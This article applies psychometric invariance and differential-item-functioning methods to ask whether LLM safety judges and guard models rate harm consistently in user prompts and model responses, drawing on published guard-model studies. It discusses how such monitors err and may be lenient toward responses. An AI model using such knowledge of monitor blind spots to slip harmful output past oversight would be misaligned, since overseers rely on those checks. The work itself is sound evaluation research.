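# Do Automated Safety Judges Measure Harm the Same Way in User Prompts and Model Responses?

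## What safety judges measure, and what equal measurement across prompts and responses would mean

A safety judge is a language model that rates how harmful a piece of text is. Developers and researchers use safety judges to rate both the prompts that users write to an AI system and the responses that a model writes. A text's *text role* is whether it is a prompt or a response. Ratings in both roles often use the same labels or numbers, so a reader might compare them and conclude, for instance, that a response was less harmful than its prompt. That comparison is valid only if a given rating stands for the same amount of harm in both roles. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they have spent decades working out how to define it and how it fails.

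### Judges and guard models

A *judge* here is a general-purpose language model that follows instructions to rate or classify a text for harm. A *guard model* is trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or harmful.

Filtering is the most familiar use of safety judges. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes the usual arrangement. A guard model first classifies the user's prompt, so that the system can block a harmful request before the main model answers it. The guard model also classifies the answer, either as a whole or token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the main model produces it.

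Ratings also feed into training. Alibaba's Qwen team used its guard model as a feedback signal to make another model safer (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team also had several general Qwen models vote on the labels for the guard's own training data. Researchers rely on judges for safety statistics too. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 41,944 prompt-response pairs, and two human annotators labelled 1,050 of them as a check. A judge that treats prompts and responses differently can therefore distort training data and published results as well as filtering decisions.

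In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate moderation tasks. Their guard model receives a list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI agent's, the conversation itself, and a required output format. The same model does both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent advises stealing one from a zoo. The correct label is "safe" for the prompt and "unsafe" for the response.

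A response rating usually takes the prompt into account. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave their judges only the query to rate queries, but both the query and the response to rate responses. The extra context can change the verdict. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, a guard model flagged responses more often when its input also contained a harmful prompt.

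### Harm as a latent quantity

Ratings are evidence about a quantity that nobody observes directly. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, calls such a quantity *latent* and often writes it as θ. Here, θ is the degree of harm that ratings should reflect. Wells notes in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research* that an engineer can check a new ruler against a very accurate one, but latent quantities have no such gold standard, and any score that stands in for θ contains error.

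Human labels are the nearest substitute, but they vary between annotators. In the check by Mishra and colleagues, two annotators read the same 1,050 pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Judges also differ from one another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges on responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people. The judges' verdicts on whether an English response was safe matched 74% of the time, but most verdicts were "safe", so matches were likely by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.04. It was 0.60 for queries about violence and other overt harms. It is therefore safer to speak of the θ behind a particular judge and set of instructions than to assume that all judges measure the same one.

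*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) cautions that a latent variable such as θ is a statistical object an analyst builds from scores, while a construct such as harm is a theoretical idea. Ratings could therefore track a single θ consistently in both prompts and responses and still miss what people mean by harm.

The standard definition of equal measurement comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Gideon Mellenbergh. In the notation of safety ratings it reads:

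F(X | θ, role) = F(X | θ)

X is the rating, F is its probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". Among texts with the same latent harm θ, ratings have the same distribution whether the texts are prompts or responses. Meredith had in mind the test scores of people grouped by characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. In the application to safety, texts replace people, and text role replaces group.

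The equation covers the whole distribution, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose a judge gives every prompt at some level of harm a 2, but gives half the responses at that level a 1 and the other half a 3. The averages are equal, but invariance fails, and a filter that blocks everything rated 3 would block half of those responses and none of the prompts. The equation does not require prompts and responses to be equally harmful overall. Wu and colleagues report that psychometricians generally agree that groups may differ in the mean and variance of the latent variable without violating invariance.

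### Why ratings may differ between roles

*Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) uses a thought experiment to distinguish the possible causes. A psychologist has no tape measure and must estimate people's height with a questionnaire.

On one item, people report whether they have trouble getting a book from the upper shelves of a library. More women than men say yes because women are shorter on average, but a man and a woman of the same height answer alike. The difference in answers reflects *impact*, a real difference between the groups in the latent quantity, which here is height.

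Another item asks whether people often have cold feet in bed. A man and a woman of the same height may well answer differently, for reasons that have little to do with height. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that groups score differently on an item even after they are matched on the latent quantity, in this case height.

The last item is "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman who is 5.8 feet tall pictures a women's team and says yes, while a man of the same height pictures a men's team and says no. Both sensibly judge their height relative to their own sex, so the item has a different meaning in each group. Like the cold-feet item, it meets the formal definition of DIF, and a statistical test that matches people on height alone would flag both. Distinguishing a faulty question from one that the groups interpret differently requires knowing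 how people arrive at their answers.

Impact is probably large in safety data because most current models refuse most harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues collected answers to 6,000 prompts from seven openly available models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Even a perfectly invariant judge would therefore give the prompts and the responses very different average ratings.

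But part of that gap arises because the labels mean different things for prompts and responses. Adding up the paper's counts by source shows that only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The other 2,658 come from two datasets in which the label marks a prompt injection, text that tries to override a system's instructions. An injection need not ask for anything dangerous. The response label records whether the model complied with a malicious intent. The paper notes that the prompt labels have two meanings. The fall from 53% to 3.66% therefore overstates how much harm the models removed.

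DIF is a matter of how a judge responds to texts that are equally harmful. A common model, which Borsboom and colleagues use for questionnaire items, gives the probability of a "yes", or here of a harm flag, as

P(flag | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The *threshold* b is the level of harm at which a flag becomes more likely than not. The *discrimination* a determines how sharply the probability of a flag rises as harm increases.

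Suppose that a is 2 in both roles, while b is 0 for prompts and 0.5 for responses. The judge then has a 62% chance of flagging a text at θ = 0.25 when it is a prompt and a 38% chance when it is a response. Wells calls this uniform DIF. The curve shifts sideways but keeps its slope, so the judge is more lenient toward responses at every level of harm.

A judge that is less sharp on responses than on prompts misses more of the harmful responses and also flags more of the harmless ones. Let b be 0 in both roles, with a equal to 2 for prompts and 0.5 for responses. At θ = 1, the chance of a flag is 88% for a prompt and 62% for a response, but at θ = −1 it is 12% for a prompt and 38% for a response. If the judge produces a numerical score, a different cut-off for responses can compensate for a shifted threshold. It cannot restore sharpness, because moving the cut-off reduces either missed harm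 or false alarms only by increasing the other.

### Whether harm should mean the same thing in both roles

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue against giving language models psychological tests designed for humans. They treat invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If it fails, they write, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. For safety ratings, there is a good case that the construct differs between prompts and responses, and that the difference is deliberate.

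Written policies often define harm separately for prompts and responses. Qwen's policy covers user inputs that raise potentially harmful topics or try to elicit unsafe answers, and model outputs that deliver harmful information or advice. Its "jailbreak" category, for attempts to override a model's instructions, applies only to inputs. The judge instructions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues print classify queries by the user's intent, as benign, dual-use or malicious, but classify responses by whether they contain anything unsafe, including factual errors and risky advice in regulated fields. A factual error would hardly make a question unsafe. When a person expresses an intent to hurt themselves, the guidelines from Inan and colleagues count any response without links to health resources as inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. This requirement has no equivalent for prompts.

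Such asymmetry is reasonable because, as Inan and colleagues put it, users generally ask for information and help, while AI agents provide them. A request for bomb-making instructions reveals an aim but supplies no instructions, while a response may supply them without any aim behind it. The decisions that follow also differ, because a prompt filter has to act on a prediction of whether the response will be harmful. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, 509 of the 6,000 prompts led at least one of the seven models to respond harmfully, and only 18 led all seven to do so. A rating of the prompt's risk and a rating of the response's outcome could therefore both be correct and still disagree about almost every conversation. Someone who takes this view would see the difference between roles as a policy choice and trying to remove it as a mistake.

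The argument works as long as nobody compares the two ratings. Saying that a response is less harmful than its prompt puts both texts on one scale. In a Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) have annotators label prompts and responses independently on a shared severity scale. The comparison requires shared labels, but they do not guarantee that annotators or judges apply them the same way. Shared labels also leave open what makes a question harmful. If harm means the help a text supplies, many alarming requests should score near zero, and if it means intent, it is unclear how to score a model's response.

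The basketball item suggests that a judge can be useful without a common scale. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish absolute measurement, on a scale that all groups share, from relative measurement, which locates each case within its own group. They show that an item for relative measurement will look biased on the absolute scale whenever the groups differ in the mean or variance of the trait. They argue against discarding such items, because they can still validly measure position within a group. Similarly, a judge might in effect rate prompts against other prompts, and responses against other responses. It could then rank the texts in each role well, which is nearly all a company needs if it filters prompts and responses separately. But its ratings could not show whether harm rose or fell between a prompt and its response.

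### Counting a judge's errors

Studies of judges report counts of right and wrong labels, but rarely thresholds or discrimination. Some of the usual summaries of these counts change with the mix of harmful and safe texts, even when the judge stays the same. Four quantities matter most. The *base rate* is the share of texts in a sample that are truly harmful, which in practice means harmful according to a human or other reference label. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags, and the *false flag rate* is the share of safe texts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The counts below are invented, with base rates close to those in Mishra et al.

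| | 1,000 prompts | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 500 | 40 |
| Harmful texts the judge flags | 450 | 36 |
| Safe texts | 500 | 960 |
| Safe texts the judge flags | 50 | 96 |
| Base rate | 50% | 4% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False flag rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 27% |

The judge errs at the same rates in both columns, yet its precision falls from 90% to 27%, because safe responses are so numerous that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the harmful ones. The same effect appears in published results. Mishra and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on responses without further training, and it had a recall of 73.5% but a precision of only 50.1%. In that test, 3.56% of responses were harmful, which puts its false flag rate at about 2.7%. If half of the responses had been harmful, the same recall and false flag rate would have produced a precision of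 about 96%.

The same caution applies to F1, the score that most guard-model papers report, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In Qwen's comparison on English benchmarks, all seven guard models from other developers have a lower average F1 on responses than on prompts. WildGuard, for example, averages 79.9 out of 100 on responses and 85.8 on prompts. These averages come from largely different collections of texts, so the gap may not mean that guard models measure harm less well in responses. Using different collections is common. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, uses five benchmarks for prompts and four for responses, with only one name on both lists. Where Qwen drew prompts and responses from the same collection, the results are mixed. WildGuard's F1 is lower on responses than on prompts in WildGuardTest (75.4 versus 88.9) but higher in Aegis 2.0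 (83.2 versus 80.7).

Recall and the false flag rate are better guides because they do not depend on the base rate. They still do not test invariance, because "harmful" texts range from mildly objectionable to catastrophic. If the curve from the earlier example, with a = 2 and b = 0, applies to both roles, the judge treats equally harmful prompts and responses identically. But if all the harmful prompts in a sample lie at θ = 1 and all the harmful responses at θ = 0.25, recall is 88% for prompts and 62% for responses. The whole gap is impact. To find DIF, an analyst has to compare prompts and responses at the same level of harm.

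## How equivalence is tested when the thing measured is a text

To compare equally harmful prompts and responses, an analyst has to estimate harm from ratings. Educational testers have the same problem with ability, which they estimate from pupils' answers but also need to know to check whether a given question is fair. They solve it by giving each pupil many questions and studying the pattern of answers. The same methods work for texts if several judges rate each one.

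### Texts as test-takers

Here texts take the place of test-takers, text roles (user prompt or model response) take the place of groups, and each judge acts as a test question, or *item* in psychometric terms. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for judges that rate the quality of summaries, dialogue and images. Its subjects are the rated texts and images, and its items are slightly different wordings of a judge's instructions. In AI benchmarks, by contrast, language models are usually the subjects of measurement rather than the instruments, as Sühr and colleagues point out.

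Testing equivalence requires more than one judge. If a judge flags 50% of prompts and 29% of responses, the responses may be less harmful, or the judge may be more lenient toward them. If a second judge reads the same texts and flags 50% of the prompts and 50% of the responses, at least one of the judges must treat prompts and responses differently, but we cannot tell which from these rates alone.

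A fourth judge makes it possible to test whether a single latent quantity, θ, underlies all the ratings. Three judges give three correlations between their ratings, just enough to estimate how strongly each judge tracks θ, so almost any data will fit. With four judges, there are six correlations but only four strengths to estimate, so the data can contradict the assumption of a single θ.

Instead of different judges, the items could be separate criteria that one judge scores, such as how specific a text is and how serious the damage would be, or the reworded instructions that Choi and colleagues use. With different judges, θ is whatever they have in common, but if the items are rewordings of one judge's instructions, θ is that judge's stable opinion. If the judge were lenient toward responses under every wording, responses would look less harmful and no item would show DIF. Rewordings are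 therefore useful for checking a judge's consistency, but they are poor evidence about whether the judge treats prompts and responses the same way.

The standard models also assume that the items' errors are unrelated once θ is fixed, and that the groups are separate samples. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because language models learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes, and because a prompt and its response come from the same conversation. An analyst who ignores this pairing will usually misstate the uncertainty of the results.

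### Levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test invariance with confirmatory factor analysis, which treats each rating as a straight-line function of the latent quantity:

X_j = ν_jg + λ_jg θ + ε_j

Here X_j is the rating from judge j, and g is the text role. The *loading* λ is the rise in the rating for each unit of θ, the *intercept* ν is the expected rating at θ = 0, and ε is error. Analysts test for equality between groups in steps.

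*Configural invariance* requires ratings to have the same structure for prompts and responses, with the same judges reflecting the same number of latent quantities. It would fail if prompt ratings reflected intent and subject matter separately while response ratings reflected a single dimension. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that scores cannot be compared across groups at all without configural invariance.

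*Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, meaning that one more unit of harm raises a judge's rating by the same amount in both roles. This is enough to compare relationships between variables, according to *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain across countries. A safety researcher could then test whether text length is as strongly related to harm in prompts as in responses.

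*Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare average harm between roles. Suppose a judge's severity rating rises by 0.8 points per unit of θ in both roles, but a text at θ = 0 gets 2.5 points as a prompt and 2.1 as a response. This judge has metric but not scalar invariance. If a model answered every prompt with an equally harmful response, the ratings would still fall by 0.4 points, and the model would appear to have made the conversations safer.

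Some analysts go on to test *strict* invariance, which also requires equal error variances and so comes closest to Meredith's definition.

### Deciding whether a level holds

Each level adds restrictions to the one before, so the models are *nested*. An analyst fits the model with and without the extra restrictions and checks how much worse the restricted version fits the data. A chi-square test shows whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. With large samples the test detects trivial differences, so many researchers rely on the comparative fit index (CFI). The CFI is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the model's misfit to that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, so 1 is best. Researchers commonly accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

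The two criteria conflicted in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a survey of 820 Peruvian university students. In a comparison of students at different types of university, the chi-square test rejected scalar invariance (p = 0.020), but CFI did not change. The researchers treated the difference as negligible and accepted scalar invariance "in a practical sense". Safety datasets can contain tens of thousands of texts, so the same conflict will be common there.

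The cut-off for an acceptable fall in CFI is a convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire for young children, applies a limit of 0.010 but notes that researchers agree on neither the best index nor the best cut-off. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allows a fall of 0.02. Suppose that the baseline misfit is 10,000, and that adding equal intercepts raises the model's misfit from 300 to 450. CFI then falls by 0.015, from 0.970 to 0.955, which fails the stricter limit but passes the looser one. CFI also sums up fit over all the items, so it may hardly change if only one of many judges fits badly.

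Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that factor analysts have neglected to test whether the configural model, the starting point for the later comparisons, fits the data properly. Those comparisons show only how much misfit each restriction adds. If a single θ does not explain the ratings of prompts, a small change in CFI is weak evidence that harm has the same scale in both roles. This objection matters for safety judges because their instructions often mix intent, subject matter and usefulness to a criminal.

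### Thresholds that depend on role

Factor analysis suits continuous scores, but most judges give a yes-or-no flag or a severity level. The *graded response model*, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 and Choi and colleagues use for judges, deals with ordered categories. With separate parameters for each role, it is

P(Y ≥ k | θ, g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_g(θ − b_gk)))

Y is the severity rating, a_g is the judge's discrimination in role g, and b_gk is its threshold for a rating of k or higher. A judge with a five-level scale has four thresholds in each role. A yes-or-no flag has only one, which reduces the model to the curve that Borsboom and colleagues use.

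A judge might have a discrimination of 1.5 for both prompts and responses, but a flagging threshold of 1.0 for prompts and 1.6 for responses. At θ = 1, a prompt is at the threshold and has a 50% chance of being flagged. An equally harmful response has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), or about 29%. The table compares this judge with one that has the same threshold in both roles but half the discrimination on responses.

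| Latent harm θ | Prompt (a = 1.5, b = 1.0) | Response, higher threshold (a = 1.5, b = 1.6) | Response, lower discrimination (a = 0.75, b = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 8% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 82% |

With the higher threshold, the percentage-point gap in flag probability varies, but the odds of a flag are always exp(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.46 times as high for a prompt as for an equally harmful response. Wallin and Huang (2026) define uniform DIF by this constant odds ratio in *Differential Item Functioning*. With lower discrimination, the DIF is non-uniform because the odds ratio changes with θ, from 0.47 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1 and 4.48 at θ = 3.

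Wallin and Huang add that non-uniform DIF does not have to reverse direction within the range that matters. If a test set contained only texts above θ = 1, the less discriminating judge would look lenient toward responses across the whole set.

With graded ratings, the two roles can also differ at one threshold and agree at the others. Suppose the judge labels texts "safe", "borderline" or "harmful". The threshold for "borderline" is 0 in both roles, while the threshold for "harmful" is 1.0 for prompts and 1.6 for responses, as in the example. At θ = 1, 82% of both prompts and responses are labeled at least "borderline", but 50% of prompts are labeled "harmful", compared with 29% of responses. A filter that blocks both upper labels would treat the roles alike, but one that blocks only "harmful" would let through a larger share of responses than of prompts.

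Estimating every threshold requires enough texts in every category. Choi and colleagues describe a judge that uses only levels 3 to 5 of a five-point scale, which leaves two thresholds to estimate instead of four. Responses often leave some categories with too few texts, because models refuse most harmful requests. If a judge never gives a response the highest rating, researchers cannot estimate its highest threshold for responses.

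### Testing one judge at a time

If a measure of harm is already available for matching, simpler tests are enough. Logistic regression models the log odds of a flag from a text's measured harm h and a role variable R, which is 0 for prompts and 1 for responses:

log odds(flag) = β₀ + β₁h + β₂R + β₃hR

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) sets out the usual sequence of tests. If β₃, the coefficient of the role-by-harm term, differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the DIF is uniform. If h measures θ perfectly, the judge with the higher threshold for responses has β₂ = −0.9 and β₃ = 0.

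When β₃ is not zero, β₂ gives the difference only at h = 0, so relying on β₂ alone can be misleading. For the less discriminating judge, β₂ is +0.75 and β₃ is −0.75. Judged by β₂ alone, it would seem stricter toward responses, but it is more lenient toward every response above h = 1.

The *Mantel-Haenszel* method, which came to educational testing from biostatistics, needs no regression curve. The analyst sorts texts into levels of measured harm, compares prompts with responses at each level, and pools the results into one odds ratio:

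α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

At harm level k, A and B are the numbers of flagged and unflagged prompts, C and D are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and N is the total. The counts below are invented to match the judge with thresholds of 1.0 and 1.6, and most of the responses are mild.

| Harm level | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 18 of 100 | 83 of 1,000 |
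| θ = 1 | 50 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| θ = 2 | 82 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| All levels | 150 of 300 (50%) | 177 of 1,200 (15%) |

Without matching, the odds of a flag are 5.8 times as high for prompts as for responses. With matching, α is 2.44, close to the true value of 2.46, and the rest of the raw gap is impact. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this separation comparing the comparable. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), where they worked, used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to detect DIF in its tests. Nathan Mantel's extension of the test, which Thayer and Zwick (1994) point to in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*, handles ordered scores, so it can be used for severity levels instead of flags.

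ETS converts α to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α)

The counts above give Δ ≈ −2.1, and the negative sign means the judge flags responses less readily than prompts. Absolute values below 1 fall in class A (negligible), those from 1 up to 1.5 in class B (moderate), and those of 1.5 or more in class C (large). Cichrová and colleagues calculate that when one group has a 50% chance of a positive score, the other has about a 39% chance where class B begins and about 35% where class C begins. The judge in the example, at 50% and 29%, is well inside class C.

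Under uniform DIF, the size of Δ is 2.35 times the discrimination times the threshold difference. A threshold difference of 0.6 therefore gives a Δ of about 2.1, which is large, for a judge with a discrimination of 1.5, but a Δ of only 0.7, which is negligible, for a judge with a discrimination of 0.5. The classes describe the effect on flags and do not directly measure how far a threshold has moved.

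The classes are also rough. Cichrová and colleagues simulated items with known uniform DIF and samples of 100 to 10,000, and the Mantel-Haenszel measure classified 59% of the items correctly. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that ETS's rule for class C often has low detection rates even in large samples, so a judge that is not placed in class C may still treat the roles differently.

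### When every judge shifts together

All these tests need a common scale of harm for the two roles, and the ratings alone are not enough to establish one. Suppose every judge has a threshold 0.6 units higher for responses than for prompts. The ratings would be the same if every judge treated the roles alike and the responses were 0.6 units less harmful. Rating more texts would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same data.

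The log odds that judge j flags a text are a_jθ + d_j + δ_j, where θ is the text's harm, a_j is the judge's discrimination, d_j is its baseline readiness to flag, and δ_j is its extra readiness to flag responses, which is zero for prompts. Adding any constant c to the harm of every response and subtracting a_j c from every δ_j leaves the log odds unchanged. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), this shift is the only ambiguity in such a model when there are at least three items (here, judges) and both groups (prompts and responses) are very large. That result assumes that each item has the same discrimination in both groups. Wallin and Huang show that if discrimination can differ between groups, the unit of measurement is also ambiguous. If every judge's discrimination were halved on responses, the data would be the same as if discrimination were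 unchanged and responses varied half as much in harm.

An *anchor*, a judge known to treat the two roles equally, resolves the ambiguity. Its δ must be zero, which rules out any shift, as *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains. A wrong anchor gives a definite but false answer. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items of equal discrimination, treated here as five judges. Their true values of δ are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so three are neutral and two flag responses too readily. If the analyst takes the last judge as the anchor, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the responses appear 0.8 units more harmful than they are. The most biased judge then looks neutral, and the three neutral judges look lenient toward responses.

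This error does not affect comparisons between judges. The last judge's δ is 0.8 higher than the first judge's under either anchor. An analyst can therefore establish that two judges differ in how they treat roles without knowing which of them is wrong.

When nobody knows which anchor is safe, statisticians can choose one by making assumptions about the pattern of DIF. One method is to choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of δ. With items of equal discrimination, this sets the median δ to zero, which gives the right answer in the example because three of the five judges are neutral. But if the true values were 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the biased majority would become the standard, and the two neutral judges would appear lenient toward responses.

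Another method, *purification*, recalculates the matching score without the items that show DIF and repeats the test. Zwick found that it improves detection when most DIF favors the same group but can reduce detection when DIF is balanced between groups. Wallin and Huang caution that a procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors that are not invariant.

Majority rules are risky when the judges are language models. Most chat models learn from conversations in which users ask and assistants answer helpfully, and that training could plausibly make all of them more trusting of assistants' text. A consensus among judges would then hide the bias the analyst is looking for.

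### Human labels, other judges or identical texts

Matching on other judges requires the fewest resources. The analyst tests one judge at a time and uses the combined rating from the rest as the measure of harm. Wallin and Huang describe this matching score as serving as the anchor. The method can reveal a judge that treats roles unusually, but it can't detect a shift that all the judges share, because that shift also affects the measure of harm.

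Human labels don't come from language models, so comparing judges against them can reveal a shift that all the judges share. But the comparison measures that shift only relative to the annotators. A judge that applies a severity scale more leniently to responses than to prompts will show DIF if the annotators apply the scale evenly, but not if they are lenient to the same degree.

Errors in the human labels can also make an invariant judge appear to treat prompts and responses differently. For example, suppose latent harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each role, prompts average 1.5 units more harmful than responses, and 60% of the variation in human labels within each role reflects real differences in harm. A high label is then more often a mistake on a response than on a prompt, because harmful responses are rarer. Among texts with the same label, prompts average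 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 units more harmful. A perfectly invariant judge with a discrimination of 1.5 would therefore flag prompts more often than responses with the same label, and the difference would be large enough to fall in class C.

This problem grows with impact, which is probably large in safety data. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces it. SIBTEST, another common DIF method, corrects for it by replacing observed averages with regression-based estimates.

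An experimenter can reassign a text's role, unlike a person's sex or ethnicity. A judge can therefore rate the same sentence once as a user's message and once as a model's reply, which avoids having to match different texts on a noisy score. If harm depends only on the words, both versions have the same harm level, θ, and any consistent difference in their ratings is DIF, even when every judge shares it.

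The method depends on that condition. When harm depends partly on who is speaking, as it does under policies that rate prompts by intent and responses by the help they give, changing the speaker also changes θ. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, treats different prompt formats as groups in benchmark testing and notes a similar complication, that changing the format alters both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model. Identical texts must also use wording that would be natural in either role. "How do I pick a lock?" is an odd reply from an assistant, and that oddness might affect the judge's rating.

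None of these methods is sufficient alone, but their weaknesses differ. A shift that appears both on identical texts and after matching on careful human labels would be hard to explain as a real difference in harm. If it appeared only after matching on human labels, label errors would be a serious alternative explanation.

### DIF testing at scale

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied an anchored DIF test to translated benchmarks. The study is only an analogy for safety judges, since it concerns correct answers rather than harm. The test-takers were about 100 openly available language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the groups were languages. The items were 250 mathematics questions from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven.

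The team first estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each language. It then chose the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, and used them to put each language on the same scale as English. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test. The team then measured how far each remaining question's difficulty moved after this correction, and adjusted the significance tests for the large number of comparisons.

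On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the Global MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to English. The average absolute shift was 1.14 logits (the log-odds units of θ) on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Across both benchmarks, Dhar and colleagues equate this to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, or 38 points among the questions with significant DIF. These averages partly reflect noise, which makes the average absolute shift greater than zero even when nothing has really moved. Still, DIF was much more common in some languages than in others, affecting 21% of Global MMLU questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili.

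The results also show that agreement in rankings cannot replace a DIF test. Rankings of question difficulty agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU, at 45%, and humanities questions had the lowest, at 24%. Judges could likewise rank texts in a similar order in both roles and still apply a different threshold in each.

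Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular questions, not from a whole language. The evidence for DIF in particular questions is strong, but the method could not have detected a shift common to all of them. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, the rankings would not change, the anchors would shift too, and the models would appear less able in Swahili. The team also tested only difficulty, because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide anchors, so the study did not examine non-uniform DIF.

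A study of safety judges, by contrast, might have thousands of texts but only a handful of judges, such as the six that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared, so it could not set aside dozens of items as anchors. Reassigning a text's role is also much easier than finding a question whose difficulty is certain to stay the same in translation. A credible anchor for judges is therefore more likely to come from the design of the experiment than from a statistical search through the ratings.

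## Microsoft's paired study of 1,250 prompts and responses

The fullest published data on how judges treat prompts and responses come from Hu and colleagues at Microsoft. They had people label the prompt and the response in 1,250 conversations on one severity scale, then tested two language models as judges of each. Their appendix gives each judge's precision and recall at every severity level, which is enough to compare how the judges treated prompts and responses that people had rated as equally harmful. They did not run an invariance test themselves.

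### How the researchers built the data

Trained annotators wrote the prompts by hand, using Microsoft's definitions of four harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (Safe = 0, Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 3). They wrote 396 Safe, 236 Low, 274 Medium and 344 High prompts. The researchers sent 289 of the prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4 and the other 961 to its gpt-5.1, with no system prompt and with content filtering switched off.

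Annotators then labelled the responses on the same scale, independently of the prompt labels. Two annotators both labelled the same 571 conversations and settled their disagreements with two further reviewers. One of the original annotators labelled the remaining 679 alone. The annotators also scored how relevant each response was to its prompt, so they must have read the two together at some point.

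The scale comes from Microsoft's *Harm categories*, a public guide to the company's content filter. The filter rates text from 0 to 7, and Hu and colleagues merged adjacent levels in pairs to get four levels. The guide describes severity as how serious the consequences of showing the content are. That definition fits a response more naturally than a prompt, because the person who wrote the prompt has already seen it.

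Human labelers rated 61% of responses less harmful than their prompts, 36% equally harmful and 3% more harmful. In 364 of the 447 pairs with equal ratings, both the prompt and the response were safe. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 89% received a less harmful response. Only 141 responses were harmful, of which 95 were rated Low, 39 Medium and 7 High.

Some of the increases are debatable. One prompt states that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe, and annotators rated it Safe. The response explains how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and they rated it Medium for violence.

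### The judges' published scores

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, an openly available Chinese model. Both received a rubric that the researchers built from Microsoft's public definitions and examples. Each judge rated every text from 0 to 7 in each category, and the researchers converted these ratings to the four merged levels. Across the four categories, each judge made 5,000 decisions about the 1,250 prompts and 5,000 about the 1,250 responses. The results here are for judges that saw only Microsoft's examples. Adding a few labelled texts from the corpus did not close the gap.

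The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four severity levels. GPT-5 scored 0.745 on prompts and 0.356 on responses. DeepSeek scored 0.655 and 0.363. Hu and colleagues conclude that responses are harder to moderate than prompts.

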